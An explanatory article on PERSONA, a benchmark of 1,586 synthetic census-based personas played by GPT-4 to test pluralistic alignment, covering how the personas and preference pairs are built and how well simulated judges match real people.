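# PERSONA: SynthLabs' testbed of simulated users for pluralistic alignment

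## Why researchers wanted simulated users

PERSONA is a dataset and benchmark for research on pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make AI systems serve people with differing values and opinions instead of one average user. It centres on 1,586 personas, which are written profiles of invented Americans with traits such as age, job, religion, politics and habits. A language model plays these personas to judge other models' answers. Louis Castricato and Nathan Lile of the start-up SynthLabs built PERSONA with Rafael Rafailov, Jan-Philipp Fränken and Chelsea Finn of Stanford University. They posted their paper, *PERSONA* (2024), as a preprint on 24 July 2024. The published version (2025) appeared in the proceedings of the 31st International Conference on Computational Linguistics (COLING), held in January 2025.

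SynthLabs builds software, some of it open source, for evaluating and steering language models. It began as a project inside EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research lab, and launched in February 2024 with seed money from Microsoft's venture fund and Eric Schmidt's First Spark Ventures (Rachel Metz, *Microsoft, ex-Google CEO back startup that aims to make AI systems work*, Bloomberg, 2024). The two groups kept working together, and in October 2024 Mahan, Anthony and colleagues announced in *RLHF and RLAIF in GPT-NeoX* that they had added training on preferences to EleutherAI's open framework for large models. In June 2025 SynthLabs was recruiting researchers and engineers to work on reinforcement learning, synthetic reasoning and alignment (*Member of Technical Staff*, 2025).

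### How pooling makes a representative user

The problem that PERSONA addresses starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a chatbot towards answers that human raters prefer. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe it in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good examples of the task. They then have it write two answers to the same question, ask people which one is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the usual assumption (the Bradley-Terry model) ties scores to choices like this:

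P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The odds that one answer is preferred to another depend only on the gap between their scores, so equal scores mean even odds. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high scores, with a penalty of strength β for drifting away from the original model.

The score depends on the question and the answer. It does not depend on who is asking.

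Suppose 1,000 users compare answers A and B, and 600 firmly prefer A while 400 just as firmly prefer B. A single reward model trained on all the votes fits them best by predicting a 60% chance that a user prefers A, which puts the gap between the two scores at ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. That gap would suit a slightly undecided person who leans towards A, but none of the 1,000 users fits that description. This imaginary person is what Castricato and colleagues mean by the "representative" user.

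The reinforcement learning step then turns the slight preference for A into a near-certainty. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the odds of A after training are (0.6/0.4) to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, that is about 58 to 1, so every user gets A about 98% of the time, including the 400 who wanted B. A smaller β, which means a weaker penalty, pushes the figure closer to 100%.

A model with no information about its user satisfies the most people by always giving the majority's answer, so this result doesn't come from bad optimisation. Always answering A satisfies 60% of users. With β at 1, the model would keep a 60/40 mix of answers, but it would give them out without regard to who wanted which, and only 52% of users would get the one they wanted (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that could tell the two kinds of user apart could satisfy all 1,000. Yet according to *Whose Alignment?*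 (2026), RLHF often works from aggregated preferences and so may encode a consensus set of values.

### What one reward model cannot do

Chakraborty and colleagues turned the intuition into a theorem. They suppose that the population consists of a finite number of groups, each with its own probabilities of preferring one answer to another. The distance between two groups is the total variation distance between those probabilities, which for a single pair of answers is just the difference between the two groups' chances of picking A: 0 if they choose alike, 1 if they flatly disagree. A reward model trained on everyone's data converges on the average of the groups, weighted by their shares of the data. The first result puts a floor under the mismatch between the pooled model's parameters φ* and the parameters φ_u that would suit group u:

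‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η_u) / 4D

η_u is the group's share of the data, ε measures how much further the group is from some reference group than any other group is, and D caps the size of the reward model's numerical features. In the example above, the factor 1 − η_u is 0.6 for the users who want B and 0.4 for those who want A. The pooled model is slightly off even for the majority, because it underestimates how strongly they prefer A.

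The theorem itself extends the mismatch to the finished chatbot. Under its assumptions, the pooled model always gives group u less reward than a model trained for that group alone, and the minimum loss rises as the group becomes smaller or more unusual. The proof assumes that the groups are distinct, that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that reward is a linear function of bounded features. The bound also applies only when ε is above zero, which means that the group is more of an outlier than any other.

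Castricato and colleagues cite this work for the claim that no single model can satisfy every group at once, which is broader than the theorem supports. The theorem rules out a good fit only for a single reward function that has no information about the user. If the question includes a description of the user, the two groups no longer disagree about the same input. Chakraborty and colleagues do train a single model, by learning a separate reward for each group and then repeatedly improving the score of whichever group is doing worst. This compromise spreads the dissatisfaction more evenly between the groups but does not remove it.

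Their experiments show how quickly a reward model can stop predicting a minority's choices. In one, they trained a reward model on the choices of two groups of simulated raters with different tastes and varied the mix. With equal numbers, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70.4% of the time. This fell to 48.8%, slightly below chance, when the first group outnumbered the second two to one, and to 42% at ten to one. Accuracy for the first group rose from 66.8% to 71.6% over the same range. The raters were GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, following written preference instructions. The experiment therefore shows what pooling does to two clearly separated sets of preferences, but not how sharply real people divide. Researchers were already using simulated users to study the problem before PERSONA appeared, though with two types of user rather than PERSONA's 1,586.

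### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three possible alternatives to giving everyone the majority's answer, and researchers have largely kept its terms. The question "Is it wrong to eat meat?" illustrates how they differ.

A model has *Overton pluralism* if it gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked whether it is wrong to kill animals for food, such a model would reply that some people think it is wrong wherever there is an alternative, others accept it if the animals live well, and others see no moral problem. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree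 with it. Someone has to decide which answers meet this standard, and deciding badly produces false balance.

*Steerable pluralism* means that a model can faithfully adopt a perspective it is given. If told that the user is a Buddhist who avoids harming animals, the model would answer from that commitment and perhaps help the user apply it to a difficult case such as leather shoes. For a cattle farmer, it would start from the view that raising animals for food is honourable work and discuss how to do it well. The danger is caricature, since a broad label like "farmer" hides the differences between the people it covers. Developers also have to decide which perspectives a model should refuse to adopt.

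*Distributional pluralism* means that a model's answers, taken together, match the spread of opinion in a population. If 70% of the population would say that eating meat is not wrong and 30% that it is, a model asked 100 times whether eating meat is wrong should say "no" about 70 times and "yes" about 30. This is useful for piloting a survey but rather odd in a personal assistant. Somebody also has to choose the population, and the model reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are.

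Distributional pluralism is the easiest of the three kinds to measure, and Sorensen and colleagues found that alignment training seems to reduce it. They compared models' answers to an international opinion survey, before and after such training, with people's answers. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, on which 0 means identical distributions. The 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 was 0.37 from American respondents before the training and 0.53 after it, while American and Japanese respondents were 0.26 apart. Most of the other models they tested also moved further from the human answers, though the survey covers only multiple-choice questions.

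The three forms can conflict, so a benchmark's designers have to choose among them. PERSONA focuses mostly on the steerable form. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalisation as part of this form. Other researchers have pursued the Overton form. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to give several perspectives in one answer.

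### Surveys, real raters and the missing panel

By 2024 researchers had plenty of methods for serving diverse users, but Castricato and colleagues saw testing those methods as the bottleneck. To find out whether a model has adapted to a person, a researcher needs that person's opinion of what the model wrote, and each existing dataset supplied only part of this information.

Some of the motivation came from opinion polling. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset built from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. The researchers gave the questions to nine language models and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the options with the answers of the whole sample and of 60 demographic groups. On most topics, the models matched the public about as well as Democrats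 and Republicans match each other on climate change. One of the most heavily trained models, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas real groups hold a range of views.

OpinionQA remains in wide use, but it is a poor guide to whether a chatbot serves its user, because people rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. Santurkar and colleagues themselves called it an open question whether their results would carry over to free-form text. They offered the dataset as a probe and warned against optimising models for it. Castricato and colleagues add that a model may predict a person's choices well and still fail to write answers that person likes. They also object that polls usually describe groups. A score for "Republicans" or "people over 65" is little help in adapting to a particular retired Republican, whose quirks may matter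 more than either label.

PRISM, a dataset of real people talking to and rating language models, comes much closer. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values, then held up to six conversations, some on a topic of their choice, some about their values and some about issues that people around them disagree on. Up to four models replied to the opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The study collected 8,011 conversations with 21 models between 22 November and 22 December 2023 and linked each rating to the profile of the person who gave it.

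The results from real people give some support to the argument about the representative user. In the American sample, no model was the favourite more than 45% of the time, even though participants compared at most four models at once. When Kirk and colleagues let 100 randomly drawn white participants choose the model for everybody, average satisfaction in the population held up well, but non-white participants were worse off. Participants still disagreed when they raised the same subject, such as whether God exists. Not all of the disagreement was about values. For example, participants marked models down for refusing to answer and liked replies that ended in a question. The sample leans towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

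PRISM has a more practical limitation for someone developing a new model. It records what 1,500 people thought of replies that 21 models wrote in late 2023, so it has no ratings of a new model's replies. Repeating the study to collect them would cost only roughly £15,750 in participants' pay, at £9 an hour for 70 minutes each. But a team tuning a method may want to test dozens of versions, and each new round would involve different people, or the same people after their views had shifted. A difference between two scores could then come from the models or from the raters.

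Sorensen and colleagues had outlined a suitable test, a "jury-pluralistic" benchmark, which scores each answer separately for every member of a chosen jury and then combines the scores by an explicit rule. They accepted that training might require computer models of the jurors, but wanted humans to validate the evaluation. There was also some reason to doubt that language models could simulate jurors. When Santurkar and colleagues told models to answer as a member of a given group, most models' answers moved closer to that group's real opinions, but only modestly.

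Castricato and colleagues simulated the judges anyway. Santurkar and colleagues had given a model one group label, but Castricato's team wrote detailed profiles of individuals, drawing traits from census records and adding a personality and habits. They took 3,868 questions that seemed likely to divide opinion from PRISM and had GPT-4 play the judges. They intend the testbed for scoring finished methods and for developing new ones, including methods in which a model learns about its users by asking them questions. A team can test a new model with the same 1,586 judges the day it is ready, make a change, and test it again the next morning.

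## How the personas and their preferences are made

Castricato and colleagues wanted their simulated users to resemble the US population, so they began each persona with demographic traits from the Public Use Microdata Sample (PUMS), a file of individual answers to the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The Bureau also publishes tables of totals. For example, a table estimates how many men in Alaska aged 25 or older have a bachelor's degree, with a margin of error, while PUMS provides a sample of the records behind that estimate (U.S. Census Bureau, 2017). According to the National Academies' *Census Data Field Guide for Transportation Applications* (2025), the Bureau began releasing such records in the mid-twentieth century so that data users could explore relationships between variables that the Bureau had not anticipated.

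Realistic personas depend on the relationships between traits such as age and work status. If 20 people in a town of 100 are over 65 and 20 are retired, those totals do not show how many are both. Drawing each persona's age and work status separately would produce, on average, only 4 personas in 100 who are both over 65 and retired (0.2 × 0.2), along with 16 younger retirees and 16 older people who are not retired. Copying whole records keeps the real combinations.

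It is unclear whether PERSONA copies whole records. The team sampled a subset of attributes that could not easily contradict one another, assembled a profile from them and asked GPT-4 whether it was consistent. They redrew profiles that failed this check, which removed about 8.5% of configurations. The paper's example of a contradiction is someone under 18 who makes hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Real people's answers about themselves should rarely clash that badly, so the team may have combined traits from different records. Or GPT-4 may have rejected real but unusual people, which would make the personas more stereotypical than the country's population.

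*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) describes the method as drawing traits from separate totals and then filtering the combinations, and objects that this filtering does not make the personas match the real joint distribution. In the imaginary town, GPT-4 would throw out a retired ten-year-old but keep most of the 16 younger retirees, because each is plausible. Castricato and colleagues compared histograms of group statistics for their personas and for census data, and found that the two "correlate strongly if not perfectly", but histograms of single traits would match even if the combinations were wrong. They still gave representativeness more attention than most persona studies did. Of the 63 that *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed, only 22 discussed it explicitly.

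### Filling in a personality

The finished profile has up to 33 attributes, which fall into six rough groups.

| Group | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Identity and origins | age, sex, race, ancestry, place of birth, citizenship, household language, ability to speak English |
| Education and work | education, employment status, class of worker, industry, occupation, detailed job description, income, veteran status |
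| Household | marital status, household type, family presence and age, fertility |
| Health | disability, cognitive difficulty, vision difficulty, hearing difficulty, health insurance |
| Beliefs | ideology, political views, religion |
| Personality and habits | Big Five scores, defining quirks, mannerisms, personal time, lifestyle |

The census survey covers most of the first four groups but not beliefs or personality, so the team needed other sources for these. For personality, they used the Big Five, a standard set of traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They drew each persona's scores from probabilities based on the Big Five Inventory-2, a questionnaire that Christopher Soto and Oliver John published in 2017. Quirks, mannerisms and "core values" came from a set the team compiled by hand, although the attribute list has no field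 called core values.

GPT-4 wrote the open-ended parts because the team had found it hard to generate individual peculiarities by rule, since one trait affects which others are believable. They divided these parts into categories such as "Lifestyle" and "Personality", selected several for each persona to keep the profiles varied, and asked GPT-4 to complete the profile. The paper's appendices don't include the hand-made set or the promised list of rules, so a reader cannot tell whether a persona's religion and politics come from population statistics or whether GPT-4 made them up.

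*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* reports simulations of three US presidential elections using personas with increasing amounts of model-written detail. Personas made only of sampled traits came closest to the real results. As the model wrote more, the simulated electorate shifted left, until every state voted Democratic in one simulation of the 2024 election. The longer profiles also seemed too positive, with much about family and community and almost nothing about hardship. PERSONA's short fields fall between bare census traits and a free-form biography. The simulations did not use PERSONA's personas, so they give a reason to expect some drift there but no estimate of its size.

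The personas may represent religion especially poorly. *The Personality Trap* (2026) examines characters that language models invented from personality-test answers alone. These characters averaged 28 to 32 years old, tended to be agnostic or outside the major faiths, and included no Muslims or Jews. PERSONA's use of census data guards against the skew in age, but nothing in the data would correct the one in religion.

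### A retired manager and a ten-year-old

The paper includes two complete profiles. One describes a 73-year-old woman born in the Philippines, a naturalised US citizen with a bachelor's degree who worked as a manager before she retired. She is married and has an income of $178,900. She scores extremely high on openness and extraversion, low on conscientiousness and agreeableness, and extremely low on neuroticism. She gestures with her hands when she talks. Gardening is both her defining quirk and one of her two pastimes. Her ideology is listed as "Liberal", her political views as "Democrat" and her religion as "Other Christian".

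Despite this detail, the profile contains little that would determine her opinion on a controversial question. Suppose she asks whether the United States should admit more immigrants. GPT-4 has to infer her opinion from her birthplace, her party and perhaps her income, although real people with the same traits disagree. Its answer is a guess about what a woman like her would think, and details such as her gardening are unlikely to make that guess more accurate.

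The other profile is of a ten-year-old girl in third grade, born in California, whose household speaks Spanish. She is extremely introverted and extremely agreeable, likes to express herself through drawing, and hums when she concentrates. Her ideology is listed as "Believes in fairness and kindness" and her political views as "Too young to have political views". The consistency check evidently did not catch her employment status, "Unemployed", a term that normally describes people looking for work.

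This girl's preference is unclear on most of the questions in the dataset. She has no view on whether abortion should be legal, for example, so she can't judge an answer to that question. GPT-4 can still adapt the answer by using simpler words or leaving out upsetting details, as a good assistant would for a child. But the resulting data point would reflect her age rather than her values, and its label would not distinguish it from a political disagreement.

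She is probably not a rare case. Roughly a fifth of Americans are under 18, so a set of 1,586 personas that followed the census closely would include more than 300 children. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) took its personas from NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA*, a set of 6 million synthetic Americans, and excluded everyone under 18. Excluding children from PERSONA would do little harm to the study of conflicting values, but researchers could no longer use it to test whether a model adapts to a child.

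### Choosing the questions

The questions come from the opening messages that real people wrote in PRISM. Castricato and colleagues started with all 8,011 messages and removed any that had no question mark or fewer than five words. They then used GPT-4 to flag controversial questions, meaning those likely to produce diverse opinions, and dropped the rest. This left 3,868 questions, or 48% of the original set. They kept 868 for testing, spread evenly across topics, and used the other 3,000 for training.

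The filter makes the dataset more useful for studying disagreement, but it relies on GPT-4 to predict where people will disagree. If GPT-4 wrongly predicts consensus on a question, no persona answers it. The question-mark rule also excludes opening messages that are requests or blunt statements of opinion, which many chatbot users write.

The team matched personas with questions at random, even though PRISM records who asked what. They did this so that a model couldn't infer a user's preferences from the topic. If mostly older people asked about pensions, for example, a model could learn to answer every pension question as an older person would like, without using the profile. With random matching, the model has to use the profile or find out about the user in some other way.

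This makes the questions less realistic, since the ten-year-old is as likely as anyone else to get one about tax policy. By contrast, *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of simulated preferences for 50 famous people, bases half of each person's questions on that person's background and interests. The other half are shared with people who are likely to want different answers. This keeps some of the realism while still testing disagreement on the same questions.

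### Turning one answer into two

Castricato and colleagues decided against the usual RLHF step of having raters compare a model's answers. Capable models have already gone through RLHF, and their answers may be too alike to represent the range of views in a population. If all the answers suit the average user, ranking them reveals little about what other users prefer.

They instead used Direct Principle Feedback (DPF), which *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) had developed for a narrower problem. DPF simplifies Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles, learns from the revisions, and then learns again from a ranking of new answers. DPF skips the ranking and treats the revision as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one.

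The method was first used to stop a chatbot from mentioning a forbidden topic, such as American universities in a service for students applying to British ones. It worked well. After training, a 13-billion-parameter model that had been told to avoid the topic mentioned it in 15% of test conversations, down from 34%, compared with 13% for GPT-4. The researchers also checked the labels by using text-similarity measures to discard pairs in which the revised answer still mentioned the topic. No similar check can establish that an answer suits a retired Filipino-American Democrat, and the PERSONA paper does not describe any filtering of its revisions.

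In PERSONA, GPT-4 first answers question x without seeing the profile. This is the answer that stands in for the representative user's. GPT-4 then receives the profile p and revises the answer to suit that persona, following the instructions r:

y_original ~ π(y | x)

y_revised ~ π(y | y_original, x, p, r)

Here π is GPT-4, and the symbol ~ means that the answer is a sample from the model's possible outputs. Each entry in the dataset then has the form

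(p, x, y_revised ≻ y_original)

which means that persona p, asking question x, prefers the revised answer to the original.

The printed instructions split the revision into two steps. In the critique step, GPT-4 takes the persona's point of view and explains what in the answer would and would not appeal to them, quoting from the profile. In the revision step, it rewrites the answer using the critique. The revision prompt contains the question, the original answer and the critique, but not the profile, so details from the profile can influence the new answer only through the critique. GPT-4 is also told to be subtle and not to refer to the persona's exact attributes, which rules out openings such as "As a liberal who loves gardening, you will agree that...".

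### How many pairs there are

For each persona, the team sampled 150 of the 3,000 training questions and made one pair per question, using 100 pairs for training and 50 for testing. They made another 50 test pairs from the 868 reserved questions. The first test set checks whether a model can predict a persona's preferences on questions it has probably seen with other personas, and the second checks whether it can do so on questions it hasn't seen.

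That makes 200 pairs for each of the 1,586 personas, or 317,200 in total, half for training and half for testing. Each training question appears with about 79 personas on average (1,586 × 150 / 3,000).

The reported number of personas varies between parts of the project. The paper's conclusion refers to 1,000 training personas and 568 test personas. The 568 is probably a slip for 586, which would give the total of 1,586 reported everywhere else. In late 2024, the collection that Castricato and colleagues posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, listed about 1,000 personas and 200,000 pairs, along with a 5,000-row subset. SynthLabs' *Dataset Card for PERSONAS (Synthetic-Personas)* also lists 1,000 personas. Since 1,000 personas with 200 pairs each would make 200,000 pairs, the public files may well consist of the training personas with all their pairs. In that case, anyone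 who wants to test a model on personas that weren't in its training data would need to set some of the 1,000 aside.

### Labels without a choice

Castricato and colleagues label the revised answer as the preferred one, assuming that a persona always prefers the answer revised for it. No human or simulated user chose between the two answers before they were labeled. To check the assumption, they had a model play the persona and compare the two answers, and it picked the revised one 96% of the time. If that rate holds throughout the dataset, the model's choice would differ from the label on about 12,700 of the 317,200 pairs.

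The 96% is weaker evidence than it looks because GPT-4 wrote both answers and judged them. A high score shows that GPT-4 is consistent about what a persona would like, but it could be consistently wrong. The score also doesn't measure whether people agree with its choices.

Tang and colleagues make the related criticisms that PERSONA's characters are invented, so their preferences can't be checked against a public record, and that using the profile to write an answer may influence it too strongly. For their own dataset, which is based on famous people, they had a small open model write varied answers without any information about who was asking. GPT-4 then picked the answer it predicted the famous person would like best, and human annotators agreed with its labels 78% of the time. This separates writing an answer from choosing one, but the preferences are still predicted, a limitation Tang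 and colleagues recognise when they suggest collecting labels from the people themselves.

Assumed labels can still be useful for training. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 10,000 similar pairs, in which the preferred answer was written with the profile and the rejected one without it, and reports better results on personalisation benchmarks. Training pairs need only push a model in roughly the right direction, but test pairs have to be labelled correctly, and a model must not be able to get them right for the wrong reason.

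### Getting the label right without reading the profile

PERSONA's printed prompts seem to make the preferred answer predictable from length alone. The critique prompt tells GPT-4 that the persona "prefers short answers" and will hate a long suggestion. The revision prompt requires fewer tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) than the original and adds, "If you make it longer you are a BAD CHATGPT." Whenever GPT-4 follows this instruction, the preferred answer is the shorter one. A program that always chose the answer with fewer tokens could then match nearly every label without reading the question or the persona's profile.

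This is an inference from the prompts, as Castricato and colleagues do not report the lengths of the answers or the score of such a program. They may have added the instruction because a model asked to improve an answer often makes it longer. But the instruction gives all 1,586 personas the same taste for brevity, in a dataset meant to capture how users differ. It also makes the 96% agreement harder to interpret, because the judge may have preferred many of the revised answers for being concise. Anyone with the released pairs could measure the problem in minutes and reduce it by keeping only pairs of similar length.

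Equal lengths would not fix a deeper problem with the design, which is also an inference. Every pair compares a tailored answer with a generic one, so an answer written for the retired manager is never compared with one written for, say, a conservative rancher. A model could therefore learn to prefer the general traits of revised answers, such as fewer caveats or a clearer point of view, for every user. It would then predict the labels well while treating all users alike, which is the failure PERSONA was meant to expose.

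Comparing users on the same material makes that failure easier to detect. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) needed several users' opinions on each PRISM question, so it used PERSONA's judging method to simulate 50 preferences per question. Castricato and colleagues' own data would also allow a stricter test without any new answers. With about 79 personas per training question, there are some 3,000 ways to pair one persona's revised answer with another's. Each pair could appear twice, once with each persona as the user, and the label would be reversed the second time. A model that ignored the profile would choose the same answer both times and score exactly 50%. The labels would still rest on the assumption that people prefer what GPT-4 wrote for them.

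## Do the simulated users choose as people would?

Castricato and colleagues compared their simulated users with people in a small study and reported the results as Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater picks each option. Two raters who both pick answer A half the time would agree on 50% of cases by chance. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6, if they actually agree on 80% of cases, and 0.8 if they agree on 90%.

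### The human study

Castricato and colleagues chose 20 personas and recruited 80 participants through Prolific, a website for finding people to take part in paid research. Four participants worked on each persona, and nobody saw more than one. Each participant read the persona's profile, picked the answer the persona would prefer for each of 10 questions, and explained why. The researchers used the majority choice of three participants and kept the fourth as a spare in case they had to discard someone's work. GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 70B, Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, then role-played the same personas.

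GPT-4's kappas with the human majority were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. If chance agreement was 50%, GPT-4 and the participants picked the same answer to eight or nine questions out of ten. With only 10 questions per persona, one changed answer moves kappa by 0.2, the full width of that range. Even if a model agreed with people 85% of the time on every persona, its kappa for a single persona would typically be off by about 0.2. Its kappa over all 200 questions would typically be off by only about 0.05. The study is therefore better evidence for the general level of agreement than for differences between personas, or between models with similar scores.

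The paper is also inconsistent about which model did best. In the text, Llama 3 and Mistral Large agreed with people more than GPT-4 and Qwen 2 did. A caption also puts Llama 3 among the best, but then lists it with GPT-4 as having a wide spread of opinions and relatively low accuracy. The second "Llama 3" is probably a slip for Qwen 2. Either way, GPT-4, which is the judge throughout PERSONA, was not the model that agreed most with the human participants.

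GPT-4 showed the highest consistency when the researchers compared the models with each other, but models can agree with each other where people don't. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) compares human raters with models judging on behalf of a persona. On ordinary prompts, people and models agreed 89.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78, near the top of PERSONA's range. On a small set of personalised prompts, the models agreed with each other every time, people agreed with models 50% of the time, and people agreed with other people only 40% of the time. Those prompts were selected for high consensus among models, so the models' perfect agreement means little, but the drop in human agreement suggests that a good kappa on one kind of question may not hold for another.

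Kappa can also be high for reasons unrelated to the persona. If one answer is better written, people and GPT-4 will both tend to choose it. Castricato and colleagues report no comparison with participants who chose without seeing the profile, which would have shown how much of the agreement came from reading it.

### Does any one trait decide the answer?

Castricato and colleagues tested how much individual attributes influence the choices, in what they call a leave-one-out analysis. For each attribute, they built 40 small personas from three other attributes and made a copy of each with the tested attribute added. They revised the baseline answers to 20 questions to suit each persona, then computed kappa between the two versions' choices. A low kappa means that adding the attribute changed many choices. They found that no single attribute overpowered the rest.

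This result is some evidence that the judge doesn't rely only on party or race. But the result would be the same if the judge hardly used the profile at all, since no attribute could then affect its choices much. A kappa over all 20 questions would also hide an attribute that is decisive on one question and irrelevant to the other 19. Religion, for example, might determine which answer about abortion a persona prefers but have no effect on a question about tax. Some of the changes may also be noise, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Running each persona twice unchanged would have given a baseline for this noise.

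### Imitating a profile and answering for oneself

The instructions to participants limit what the human study can show. Participants were told to put themselves "into the mindset" of a person who might not exist, and to answer as that person rather than from their own preferences. They did not need to share any traits with the persona. Like GPT-4, they were guessing what somebody would like from a list of attributes.

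The study supports the claim that people and models read a profile in much the same way, but it doesn't show whether real people with those traits would choose as the model does. If a participant and GPT-4 both notice "Philippines" and "Democrat" in the retired manager's profile and pick the answer that is more welcoming to immigrants, they agree perfectly. A real woman with this profile might have waited years for her own visa and prefer the stricter answer, and the study could not detect this. The same 80 participants could have helped to test the model's choices by filling in profiles of themselves and choosing for themselves.

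SynthLabs says on its dataset card that the paper showed a strong correlation between the data and "real human preferences", and hopes that the data can stand in for preferences on more controversial matters. According to the paper's more cautious limitations section, the feedback may not perfectly mimic real preferences, and models may be worse at playing people from underrepresented or marginalised groups.

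*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) compared how well GPT-4 and crowd workers could guess a real person's survey answer from that person's profile. The test used 300 cases from OpinionQA, a dataset of Pew survey questions, and each guess was between two answers. GPT-4 and the crowd workers did about equally well, and both were wrong more than a third of the time.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back participants from PRISM, the source of PERSONA's questions. Two years after the original study, 530 of them talked with four models without knowing which was which, and ranked them. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, then played each participant, using their demographics, their description of their values and their statement of how an AI should behave. Kirk and colleagues cite PERSONA as an example of this standard approach. The simulated user ranked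 the models from the participant's real transcripts in one version, and after holding its own conversations with them in the other.

The table compares these results on a common scale, by applying the kappa formula to the published percentages.

| Study | Who guessed, and what | Matched the real person | Chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | GPT-4, survey answer | 62.3% | 50% | 0.25 |
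| Dong and colleagues | Majority of three crowd workers, survey answer | 63.3% | 50% | 0.27 |
| Dong and colleagues | GPT-4, preferred reply in PRISM | 72.8% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Kirk and colleagues | GPT-4o with the real transcripts, favourite of four models | 40.1% | 25% | 0.20 |
| Kirk and colleagues | GPT-4o after its own conversations, favourite of four models | 32.3% | 25% | 0.10 |
| Kirk and colleagues | Participants' own ratings against their own rankings | 68.8% | 25% | 0.58 |

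All the guesses about real people scored well below the 0.6 to 0.8 that GPT-4 reached with people imitating a persona. The tasks differ, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much PERSONA's human study overstates the match between simulated users and real people. As the last row shows, people often rated one of the four conversations highest but ranked another first, so nobody could score 100% at guessing their favourite.

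The profiles contributed little even to the 0.46 on PRISM. When Dong and colleagues repeated the test with only the person's religion in the profile, GPT-4 was right in 723 of 995 cases (72.7%). In the same breakdown, it was right in 720 of 991 cases with the full profile (also 72.7%). They explain that one of the two PRISM replies was often so much better that almost anyone would prefer it. On OpinionQA, where quality can't reveal the person's answer, the full profile did help, but it raised accuracy only from 58.8% to 63.4%. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) similarly reports that, for design choices, personas with no features gave nearly the same preferences as detailed ones, and that adding detail did not systematically bring them closer to people's preferences.

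Real participants also didn't share the dislike of long answers that PERSONA's prompts give every simulated user. In PRISM-X, each additional 100 characters in a model's first reply multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by about 1.57. These replies were short, averaging between 262 and 355 characters depending on the model. People may well lose patience with an essay, but it is clearly a poor assumption that everyone prefers short answers.

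### Simulated people are too alike

Several studies suggest that mistakes about individuals are not random, and that simulated people are more uniform and more predictable than real ones. Random mistakes would do less harm because they would cancel out over a large population.

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) measured how often simulated users disagree about the best of eight good answers to the same prompt in *PersonalLLM*, a rival testbed published at the ICLR conference in 2025. They had a reward model score the answers on behalf of 500 short profiles from PersonaHub, a large collection of invented people. A single answer won a majority of the votes on close to 90% of prompts, compared with about half for PersonalLLM's own simulated users. At least five of the eight answers were somebody's favourite on 30% of prompts for the PersonaHub profiles and on roughly 60% for PersonalLLM's users.

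PersonalLLM's users have no biographies. Each one is a different weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, so user i's score for answer y to prompt x is

R_i(x, y) = Σ_b w_ib · RM_b(x, y)

where RM_b is the score from reward model b and w_ib is the weight that user i gives it. The researchers draw the weights at random, and a setting in the draw determines how much the users differ. The figure of about half is therefore partly a design choice, and more disagreement is not automatically more realistic. The comparison also pits 1,000 of their users against 500 profiles, which makes it slightly easier for an unusual answer to find a supporter. Nor did Zollo and colleagues test PERSONA's own profiles, which are longer, or GPT-4 as the judge. Their result shows that giving a model many different profiles does not guarantee many different preferences.

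This problem is hard to detect in PERSONA's preference pairs, because the pairs look diverse whenever the revised answers differ. A better test would give all the personas the same set of answers and count how many different favourites they picked.

Real people also hold combinations of opinions that simulated people tend to lack. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared personas simulated by 28 language models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They measured how strongly the answers to 52 questions were correlated, for example by how much of the variation a single underlying dimension could explain. The personas' answers were substantially more correlated than people's. Controlling for demographic traits also weakened the correlations far more for the personas, which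 means the models were deriving more of each persona's opinions from demographics.

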